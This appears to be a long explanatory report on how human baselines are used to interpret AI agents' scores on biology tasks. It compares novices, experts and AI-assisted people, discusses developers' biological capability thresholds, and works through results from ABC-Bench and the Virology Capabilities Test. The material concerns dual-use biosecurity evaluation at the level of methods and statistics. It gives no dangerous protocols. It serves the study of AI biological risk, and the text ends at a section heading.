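# Human comparisons for biology agent scores: who is tested, for how long, and what the result shows

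## What a human comparison adds to a biology agent's score

AI developers, government institutes and biosecurity groups test language models on practical biology tasks such as designing DNA fragments, analysing data and programming a laboratory robot. They do this because a model that performs these tasks well could speed up research, but could also help someone with little training do harm. A human comparison compares the model's score with a human baseline, which is the scores of a defined group of people who attempted the same task under known conditions.

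Suppose an AI system scores 0.6 out of 1 on a biology task with several steps. If novices (people with little or no practical experience of the biology) score 0.1 with a web browser, the system can do something that most untrained people cannot. If domain experts (people with a doctorate or equivalent experience in the field) score 0.3, the system's score is twice that of the people a laboratory would normally hire for the job. If novices who may use AI score 0.7, they do better than the system alone, so judging the risk from the 0.6 alone would underestimate it. All three could be true at once, and none of them can be inferred from the 0.6.

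Published reports often don't give readers enough information to compare an agent's score with human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, notes that developers may describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Some reports give no human comparison even where one would matter a great deal.

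### Agents, multi-step tasks and partial credit

An agent is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works through a task in many steps with tools such as code, databases and web search. A chatbot can answer a question in a single response, while an agent writes some code, runs it, reads the error message, looks something up and tries again until it has something to submit. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the work of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contrasted tests built on single questions about failed virology experiments with tests in which agents carry out biology tasks directly. An agent's score depends on both the model and its tools, so the same model may score quite differently without a code interpreter.

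In a multi-step task, later steps depend on earlier ones, and a grader can check the end product. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of three agent tasks, includes a harmless example. The agent must write a script for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves small measured volumes between the wells of a plastic plate. The script should make the robot join pieces of DNA by Gibson assembly, a routine method in molecular biology. The agent reads the instruction manual, calculates the volume of each liquid, writes the transfers and the incubation into the script, runs it in the manufacturer's simulator, corrects what fails and submits the script. If it miscalculates a volume near the start, the reaction may fail even though every later line of code is correct.

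The robot script task gives partial credit. A program checks whether the code runs, whether the volumes and reagents are correct, and whether the incubation is right. The agent earns credit for each criterion it meets, and Liu and colleagues average the results over ten runs. Very different agents can have a mean of 0.6. One might write six perfect scripts and four that score zero. Another might meet three of five equally weighted criteria every time and never produce a script that assembles DNA. The first would be quite useful to anyone who can tell a good script from a bad one. Human averages are ambiguous in the same way, since an expert mean of 0.3 could come from a few people who solved the task and many who scored near zero, or from a group whose members all earned about a third of the credit.

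### The four conditions and their pairs

People and agents can attempt the same task under four conditions:

- a person without AI, usually a novice with internet access;
- a similar person with AI, who in the case of a novice is an AI-assisted novice;
- the agent alone;
- a domain expert without AI.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) has results for all four on four sets of computer-based questions, but many studies cover only two or three.

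A study of AI assistance compares people who use AI with a control group who don't, and the result depends on what the control group may use instead. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group had Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and read-only access to discussion forums. The researchers blocked language models on the laptops and the network, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. The AI group had the same websites plus the models. A control group with no internet would have been easier to police, but the researchers would then have credited the models with help that a search engine already provides.

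Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) chose a different comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, telling their control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. This is less tidy but arguably closer to the choice people really face.

The table below compares each pair using the scores from the opening example, assuming the agent and the AI-assisted novices use the same model.

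| Pair | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with AI minus novice without AI | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | Uplift |
| Agent alone minus expert without AI | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | The agent's standalone capability relative to trained people |
| Agent alone minus novice without AI | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | What a novice would gain by handing over the whole task, if nothing went wrong in the handover |
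| Novice with AI minus agent alone | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | What the person adds to the AI, or costs it when the number is negative |
| Novice with AI minus expert without AI | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | How far AI makes up for missing training |
| Expert without AI minus novice without AI | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | How much training matters on this task |

The bottom row helps interpret an agent's score even though no AI appears in it. If experts barely beat novices, the task probably does not measure expertise, or the experts were working under conditions that kept them from using it. In either case, outscoring those experts does not show that an agent has expert skill.

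People most often confuse the top two rows, partly because the same organisation may publish both. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that models exceed the institute's baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended chemistry and biology questions. The institute also found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The first result compares models with experts and the second compares people with other people, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

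### Why uplift and standalone capability can come apart

Standalone capability is what an agent achieves without a human working alongside it. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than similar people do without it. Keen AI users may differ from other people in skill or motivation, so many uplift studies randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

Some organisations use "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usages. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK institute ties uplift studies to how bad actors might use AI for real-world harm. The developer Anthropic similarly focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI, another developer,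 rarely uses the term, and has applied it to changes in performance between one model version and the next, which a company could report without testing any people.

With the definition used here, a little arithmetic shows how the two quantities relate:

uplift = (agent alone − novice without AI) + (novice with AI − agent alone)

An agent's uplift is the gain from a perfect handover, plus whatever the person adds or minus whatever they lose when using the model. The experts' score isn't part of this calculation, so an agent's lead over experts doesn't establish its uplift, which depends on how a real person performs with the model.

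Bean and colleagues compared language models working alone with people using them, though in medicine rather than laboratory biology. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. Three language models working alone on the same scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

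The losses came in two stages. First, when talking with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of cases. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out part of what the model needed to know. Second, even when the model made a correct suggestion, users often failed to include it in their final answer. The models were of the 2024 generation, and a medical complaint at home is very different from a cloning experiment, so the percentages should not be applied to biology agents. The same problems may well occur in biology, though, because a novice there also has to know which details to mention and which suggestion to trust.

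Hong and colleagues found a gap of this kind in biology. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, some of which had outscored experts. Yet 5.2% of the novices with AI (four people) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone (five people). These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The novices had particular trouble with molecular cloning, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Part of the gap also arises because the benchmarks were done on a screen and the trial at a bench.

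In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a paper-based study at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks using either a search engine or a model. Specialists judged 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans to contain expert-level instruction, but the biology plans showed no "material" uplift over the search engine. Material uplift required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch with AI and for people who used it to revise a plan they already had. The model could therefore have provided a smaller benefit that did not meet this threshold.

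An agent can also help novices a lot without matching experts. If an agent scores 0.25 where experts score 0.3 and novices 0.05, a novice who submits the agent's answer scores five times higher than they would alone, but still below the experts. Large gains among learners do occur. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of students with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis, against 32.4% without one. That difference measures how much the model helped the students, regardless of whether the model alone matched a specialist or fell well short.

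People using an agent can score higher than the agent does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very difficult questions, Zhang and colleagues found that AI-assisted novices scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211.

The two measures may draw closer as agents improve, because a novice who can hand over a whole task in one sentence and get back a finished file has fewer chances to leave something out or discard a right answer. Testing this prediction requires a study with human participants, since it depends on how people behave.

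### What a comparison has to fix

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a well-scoped claim specifies the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the alternative to AI, and the period. The main result of Hong and colleagues can be stated in this form. Among 153 novices over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completion of the core tasks, compared with the internet alone. The claim that "the model performs at expert level" is not well scoped because it leaves these details out.

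No single design for a human comparison suits every purpose. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue that the design should depend on the threat being studied. A study of the threat from lone amateurs, for example, needs different participants from one about organised groups.

The first thing to check in a human comparison is who was tested, because "novice" and "expert" are equally loose labels. Gupta and colleagues required their biology non-experts to have passed at least one relevant college course. Half of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological fields, while those who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues included graduates in English and film.

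The comparison also depends on the time limit. Five hours may be more than enough for one task and far too short for another, and the same limit does not constrain a person and an agent equally. Even when both sides get equal hours, the cost of those hours can differ widely. It also matters whether people have the same manuals, databases and simulators as the agent, and whether they may work in their usual way.

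It is harder to tell how much effort went into a result. Paid participants may not try their best, and an agent's performance depends on how carefully someone has written its instructions. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report how they elicited human performance, along with who the participants were, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's.

The last step, calculating the score, can still reverse the result. Safety training leads some models to refuse biology tasks. If the agent in the opening example refuses in half of its attempts and averages 0.6 on the rest, counting refusals as zero lowers its score to 0.3. It then no longer outscores the experts.

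## Matching the comparison to the safety question

Developers test models for dangerous biology skills mainly to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety policies require those safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. A biological threshold usually describes, often loosely, a type of person, what that person might achieve with the model, and a baseline without the model for comparison. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for instance, covers models that could help people with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools people had in 2021.

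A human comparison bears directly on a threshold only when it matches the threshold's people, outcome and baseline, though one that doesn't match may still be a good study of something else. For OpenAI's High threshold, a study in which an agent outscores virologists has the wrong people, a study of novices answering multiple-choice questions has the wrong outcome, and a study that gives its control group last year's chatbot has the wrong baseline.

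### The current wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention".

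OpenAI still uses 2021 as the baseline for measuring assistance in its latest published wording. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats the definition of High with the same year. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* but announced no change to the biological thresholds. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still sorts its biology tests into those for High and those for Critical.

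The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates non-novel weapons from novel ones. The non-novel threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and to deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's definitions, labels this threshold CB-1.

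The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do from start to finish what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. The baseline for comparison might be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold concerns harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

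Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios. "Additional", as defined in a footnote, means relative to a baseline without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower, "tracked" level for uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm.

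### Matching the person and the outcome

The people in OpenAI's High threshold and in CB-1 are not complete beginners, so the non-experts tested by Gupta and colleagues are a better match than those tested by Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had studied film. The mismatch could matter quite a lot. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial with film graduates would underestimate the uplift that concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

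More training does not always mean more uplift, though. Chan and colleagues argue that states and similarly resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, although even a modest gain for them could matter more. Lone individuals mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack practical skill. The reviewers therefore want developers to report uplift separately for each group of users. This is particularly necessary given Google's wording, because "low to medium resourced" describes what people can afford without specifying their knowledge.

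The thresholds also differ in the outcomes they cover. OpenAI's High threshold ends when someone has created the threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 continues through deployment, so a laboratory trial that models production covers more of OpenAI's threshold than of Anthropic's. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, which a trial alone cannot measure. Suppose a trial on a harmless stand-in task suggests that a model would raise the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 3%. If ten groups a year each made one attempt, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The trial provides the two percentages, but analysts have to estimate the number of attempts and the harm from each success separately.

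Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so every study uses a safe substitute, and some substitutes are much closer to the real outcome than others. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work.

None of the policies gives a number for "meaningful" or "significantly" either. OpenAI gives examples of meaningful assistance, such as troubleshooting advice that works and information similar to what a person would get from a subject expert. These examples help a grader judge a model's answers, but they don't specify how many more novices would have to succeed. Another team could reasonably choose half or twice the minimum gain that Gupta and colleagues used and reach a different verdict from the same data, which is a good reason to set the number before the trial starts.

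### Which comparison fits which threshold

The table applies these distinctions to each threshold. "Direct" means as direct as a safe substitute task allows.

| Threshold | Direct comparison | Indirect evidence | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with basic technical training who use the model, against similar people with 2021 tools | Agent alone against experts or novices; uplift over today's internet | Uplift for experts designing something new |
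| OpenAI Critical, expert route | Experts with the model against similar experts without it, on novel design work | Agent alone against experts on design tasks | Uplift for novices following known methods |
| OpenAI Critical, autonomous route | No human comparison: the agent either completes the whole cycle or does not | Agent's scores on separate stages, with expert scores as a guide to their difficulty | Uplift for any group of people |
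| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals and groups with, for example, a science degree, with and without the model | Agent alone against experts; uplift on computer-based parts of the work | Uplift for world-leading specialists |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team with the model against a similar team with a leading specialist and only 2023 AI | Agent alone against leading specialists; the same kind of team with and without the model | Uplift for novices |
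| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources, with the model and without generative AI, in the reference scenarios | Agent alone against experts | Uplift for a well-funded state programme |

The table lists an agent's lead over experts only as indirect evidence. For High and CB-1, this is because standalone capability does not establish uplift. CB-2 comes closest to a direct comparison between model and expert, but Anthropic has in mind perhaps a few hundred people in the world, and the experts in most published baselines are much less rare. Outscoring the median PhD biologist therefore does not show that an agent could replace one of those few hundred.

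CB-2 also calls for comparing the model's help with a leading specialist's, which evaluators rarely do. In an invented example, teams are scored out of 100 on a safe design project. Teams working alone average 20, teams with the model average 35, and teams with a leading specialist average 60. The model adds 15 points and the specialist adds 40, so the model helps considerably but provides only about 38% of the specialist's gain and does not substitute for the specialist.

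This result would have been harder to dismiss under Anthropic's wording before May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier threshold focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A gain from 20 to 35 might well have counted as assistance. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat of concern better, and ConductAtlas reports that the company regards it as a clarification. But a trial that compares teams with and without the model tests the old wording directly and the new wording only indirectly.

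Indirect evidence is often more useful for ruling a capability out than for establishing it. OpenAI writes that some of its evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a high score on them does not prove that it has. If skilled testers cannot get an agent to do an essential step, a novice is unlikely to succeed. But the company also treats the result of a single effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a poor score after little effort is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. A "High" label can therefore reflect the company's uncertainty rather than measured uplift.

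### What would people have without the model?

The counterfactual is the situation without the model. Evaluators have three main options for it: the tools of a fixed past year, today's internet without AI, or the AI that people can already use. This choice can change the result more than any improvement in the model.

Imagine that a developer has a new model and tests similar novices on a harmless laboratory task. The invented results are as follows.

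| What the novices may use | Novices who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 40 points |
| Today's internet without AI | 14% | 36 points |
| Best AI already available | 46% | 4 points |
| The new model | 50% | |

People who use the new model succeed equally often in both comparisons, but the uplift is large relative to 2021 and almost zero relative to the AI already available. A press release could accurately report a fivefold improvement or a negligible one, depending on which baseline it used.

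The four-point difference between the 2021 internet and today's comes from things like better tutorials and free software. To measure how much AI contributes, an evaluator should exclude those points by using today's internet as the baseline. The points should count if the evaluator wants to know how much easier the task has become since 2021 for any reason.

#### The case for a fixed reference

A fixed reference stops risk from building up unnoticed. Suppose ten successive models each raised novices' success by four points, taking it from 10% to the 50% in the example, and the developer requires stronger safeguards when uplift reaches ten points. If the developer compares each model with its predecessor, no model triggers the rule, even though success has risen fivefold. The third model would trigger it if each were compared with 2021, because uplift would then be twelve points.

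OpenAI applies this idea when choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that a harm be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker, or at the same cost with existing tools (for example, those of 2021) and without frontier AI. A harm still counts as net new if a widely available chatbot already makes it possible.

A fixed reference is also cheaper, because a developer can in principle test one control group and reuse its results for later models, as long as the task and the kind of participant stay the same.

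Researchers cannot fully recreate the 2021 baseline, because websites have changed and participants may have learned some of their biology from chatbots. In practice, they use today's internet and keep AI away from the control group, as Hong and colleagues did. If the internet has improved since 2021, this control group does better than a 2021 group would, and the study understates uplift relative to OpenAI's reference. In the invented example, it would find an uplift of 36 points instead of 40. If so, clear uplift over today's internet is good evidence of uplift over 2021, but a small or null result leaves some doubt.

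A fixed reference also becomes less informative over time, because once capable models have all passed it, a developer can no longer use it to tell a slightly risky release from a very risky one. For example, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated all three models in the family, including the smallest and cheapest, as High for biology and chemistry.

#### The case for a moving reference

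If a developer withholds the model in the example, novices can still reach 46% with other AI, so releasing it adds four points. A moving reference isolates this increase, which is relevant to a release decision today because withholding the model would not restore the conditions of 2021.

Google uses both kinds of reference, for different decisions. To judge whether a model has reached the critical level, it compares the model with a baseline without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk of release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few protections. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a model, even one with "critical risk", if a rival had already released a similar one.

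This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can go wrong when every developer relies on it, because one poorly protected model lowers the standard for all the others. Anthropic is also concerned about competition. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, while its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument is about which safeguards a company can realistically promise. It doesn't justify measuring a model's capability against a moving reference, and a developer could accept it and still report the full 40 points.

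"AI already available" should mean only models that will help with dangerous requests, and the best existing model may reliably refuse them. Suppose the model behind the 46% does refuse, and the best model that would help brings novices only to 25%. Releasing the new model without safeguards would then add 25 points.

Small additions are also hard to measure. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a study needs about 17 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50% at the 5% significance level, and about 2,400 in each group to detect a rise from 46% to 50%. Trials the size of Hong and colleagues', which had 153 participants, would probably find no significant uplift over existing AI for any of the ten models in the invented series. A developer could mistake those ten results for evidence that nothing had changed.

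Reporting both figures avoids much of this trouble but requires an extra control group that uses existing AI. Reporting both matters most for CB-1, because Anthropic's wording specifies no counterfactual. Two evaluators could use the invented results to defend opposite verdicts on that threshold, one citing 36 points and the other 4.

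## Comparing agents with domain experts

A domain-expert baseline shows whether an agent can do work that normally takes people years to learn. To build one, an evaluator has to decide which training counts, check that the participants have it, give them tasks that match it, and test enough of them to get a stable average. Mistakes in the first three steps tend to lower the experts' score, which makes the agent look better than it is.

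### Finding the right experts

Who counts as an expert should depend on the step that the task represents. For a task about joining DNA, the relevant experts are people who regularly clone genes, and a doctorate in ecology has little relevance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that "expert" could cover people whose knowledge has little to do with the threat, so they want developers to name the experts' fields. Developers should also disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as recruiting every expert from the same research group.

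Highly qualified people can still be a poor comparison group if their expertise is in a different field from the task. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the results of experiments, about 74% of the human participants had doctorates, 18% had master's degrees and 8% had bachelor's degrees. Nearly half were biologists, a third were chemists and the rest were physicists. The researchers matched the tasks to each person's field, because a physicist guessing the result of a cell culture experiment would lower the human average without showing how well biologists can predict it.

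Evaluators can check expertise by reading CVs or asking people what they are good at. Both methods are quick, but they can fail to show that a skill has lapsed, as when someone with two years of Python experience last used it in 2019. A short qualifying exercise would reveal lapsed skills. But it would also exclude some people with doctorates and long experience, so the evaluator would have to describe the baseline as biologists who passed the exercise.

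### The experts and agents in ABC-Bench

For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. Participants also needed at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and at least two years of experience with Python. The researchers checked CVs, paid $200 per task for up to five hours' work, and told them not to use AI.

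The participants attempted the same three tasks as the agents:

- **Fragment design.** Suppliers can only make DNA up to a certain length, so the participant divides a longer sequence into fragments that a supplier can make and that Gibson assembly will join correctly.
- **Synthesis screening.** This is a dual-use task related to the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders.
- **Robot script.** The participant writes the code that makes a liquid-handling robot carry out a Gibson assembly.

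The experts spent 175 hours on these tasks in total. The table gives their mean scores and those of eight models over ten runs. The models' scores exclude refused attempts. An asterisk marks a model that refused at least half of its attempts, and a dash marks one that refused 90% or more.

| | Fragment design | Synthesis screening | Robot script |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts scored** | 12 | 13 | 9 |
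| **Expert mean** | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | – | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | – | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | – | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

All eight models beat the expert mean on fragment design and the robot script, and the four models scored on synthesis screening also beat the expert mean on that task. Liu and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that the experts averaged 24% across the tasks and the best model, Grok 3, averaged 53%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averages 91% in the table, but its average may not be strictly comparable with Grok 3's because the team kept revising the prompts.

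The expert means are rather uncertain because so few people took part. For fragment design, the standard error with 12 people is 0.12, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.59 for the mean. Gemini's 0.94 could be anywhere from about 1.6 times to more than ten times what such experts would average. Even so, most of the models' leads are too large to be explained by which experts happened to take part. One exception is Claude Sonnet 4's lead on the robot script, where its average and that of the nine experts are both so imprecise that chance could plausibly explain the gap.

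Halving the standard error would require four times as many people, which for fragment design means 48 instead of 12. At $200 each, the extra 36 would have cost $7,200 in fees, though recruiting that many biologists who program may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

#### What the experts got wrong

Some of the experts' errors were biological, such as ruling out suitable overlaps too early when designing fragments. Others were programming errors, in which the code did not carry out the intended logic. The researchers fixed simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring, which was sensible because these slips have nothing to do with cloning. Agents make such slips too. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench in April 2026, the model reasoned well about the biology but sometimes submitted Python scripts with indentation errors.

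If the experts lost most of their credit to programming errors, the mean of 0.33 underestimates how well biologists can design fragments, and part of the agents' lead comes from coding. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary of the results for general readers, identifies coding as the area where agents most consistently outpaced the experts. It suggests that synthesis screening may be the more relevant comparison for biosecurity, because that task required biological creativity and people were most competitive on it.

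The scores support this only for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 leads the experts by 0.63 on fragment design but by only 0.17 on synthesis screening, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads by similar margins on both, 0.61 and 0.56. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of that model without refusal training set a new high score on the screening task in 2026. Any advantage experts had in creative work was probably temporary.

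### Virologists tested on their own specialties

The Virology Capabilities Test has a different expert baseline. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a long task, so a model can take it without tools.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each virologist had to have done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322.

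For the baseline, virologists answered only questions in their self-declared areas of expertise. They could consult anything except language models and colleagues, and they averaged 22.1%.

The strict question format helps explain why this score is surprisingly low for people working on their own specialties. Each question has four to ten statements, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the participant must pick out all the correct ones. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right 0.74⁵ = 22% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time would score 44%. So a model can double the experts' score with a moderate advantage on each statement.

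The answer key is also only what a few virologists agreed on. An expert who disagrees with them is marked wrong, even if their own method works well in their laboratory. SecureBio interprets the result to mean that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus, while models are good at it because they have learned from so many people's writing.

In the first published results, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% (81st percentile) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% (75th percentile). Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. By April 2026, SecureBio had measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, and it outscored every virologist tested.

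#### Comparing scores on the same questions

The figures of 43.8% and 22.1% come from different sets of questions, because o3 answered every question and each virologist answered only some. To find o3's percentile, SecureBio compared it with each virologist on the questions that person answered. For example, a virologist who scored 30% on 20 cell culture questions would rank below a model that scored 40% on the same 20, whatever the model scored on other questions. This comparison is fairer because some specialties may have harder questions than others.

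*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which SecureBio modelled on the virology test. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the expert reference. According to a note, the expert figure comes from specialty subsets rather than the full set of questions, a difference that reports don't always make clear. A reader can conclude that the models did well, but can't calculate their lead over a specialist by subtracting one figure from the other.

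Matching questions to experts' narrow specialties leaves few questions per person. On World Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a handful of people have, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio still places the model in the 100th percentile. Discounting a score based on two questions is reasonable, but an evaluator should set the minimum number of questions before seeing the results.

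### Different experts, different baselines

ABC-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test use different tasks as well as different experts, so comparing their results can't show how much the choice of expert matters. Giving a single task, such as fragment design, to three kinds of people who could all reasonably be called experts would avoid this problem.

A cloning specialist designs DNA fragments every month, usually with dedicated software. A general biologist, perhaps an immunologist, learned the principle as a student but would have to look up the details. A biologist who programs may design fragments only occasionally but can turn a written method into working code. In an invented example, the specialist scores 0.8 with the usual software, the biologist who programs scores 0.35, and the general biologist scores 0.15. An agent that scores 0.6 does better than both biologists but worse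 than the specialist.

The specialist's score is the right one for judging whether the agent could replace scarce expertise. The general biologist's score shows how far the task goes beyond ordinary training in biology. A biologist who programs can be compared with the agent in the same format, since both must submit work a computer can check. Liu and colleagues tested biologists who program, partly because the tasks required code. They acknowledge that a cloning expert would more naturally use a design tool or work by hand.

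Programming may matter as much as biology in the fragment design task. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to people who knew Python but had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those working without AI averaged 0.167, half the experts' 0.33. The studies differed in their conditions, and the expert mean is so uncertain that the true difference could be much larger or close to zero. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 0.051 and experts scored 0.222, which is better evidence that the experts have a skill other people lack.

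Liu and colleagues state that there is "no consensus on who exactly constitutes an 'expert'" and recommend testing other kinds of expert. They conclude only that models can match or exceed many members of a group one would expect to do well. This finding does not support the much broader claim that AI now outperforms biologists.

#### One expert or several

An evaluator must also decide whether the baseline is a typical expert, the best one, or a group. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in AI research rather than biology, uses the best human attempt at each task. At least two people from a pool of 24, all with directly related research experience, attempted each task.

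In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), up to five domain experts tried each question about a real biological dataset. Anthropic counted a question as solvable by humans if any expert got it right.

The human baseline depends heavily on whether it is the average score of individual experts or the share of questions that at least one expert solves. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of solving a given question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.7² = 51% with two experts and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% with five. An agent that scores 60% would beat the individual average and the two-expert baseline, but not the five-expert baseline.

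On BioMysteryBench, the expert panel solved 76 of the 99 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on those 76 and 23.5% on the other 23. Anthropic highlights that its models solve some questions that no one on the panel solved, which is a real achievement. But the panel's score on those 23 questions is zero by definition, so any correct answer there beats it. Over all 99 questions, the panel solved 77% and Opus 4.6 averaged about 65%.

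The panel had up to five people's attempts at each question, while the 65% is the model's average for a single attempt, so this result does not mean that a typical bioinformatician would beat the model. Comparing the model with one expert requires the average score of individual experts. For a comparison with a panel, an evaluator could give the model five attempts as well, but this is still imperfect because one model's attempts may be more alike than those of five people.

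### Does beating experts make an agent dangerous?

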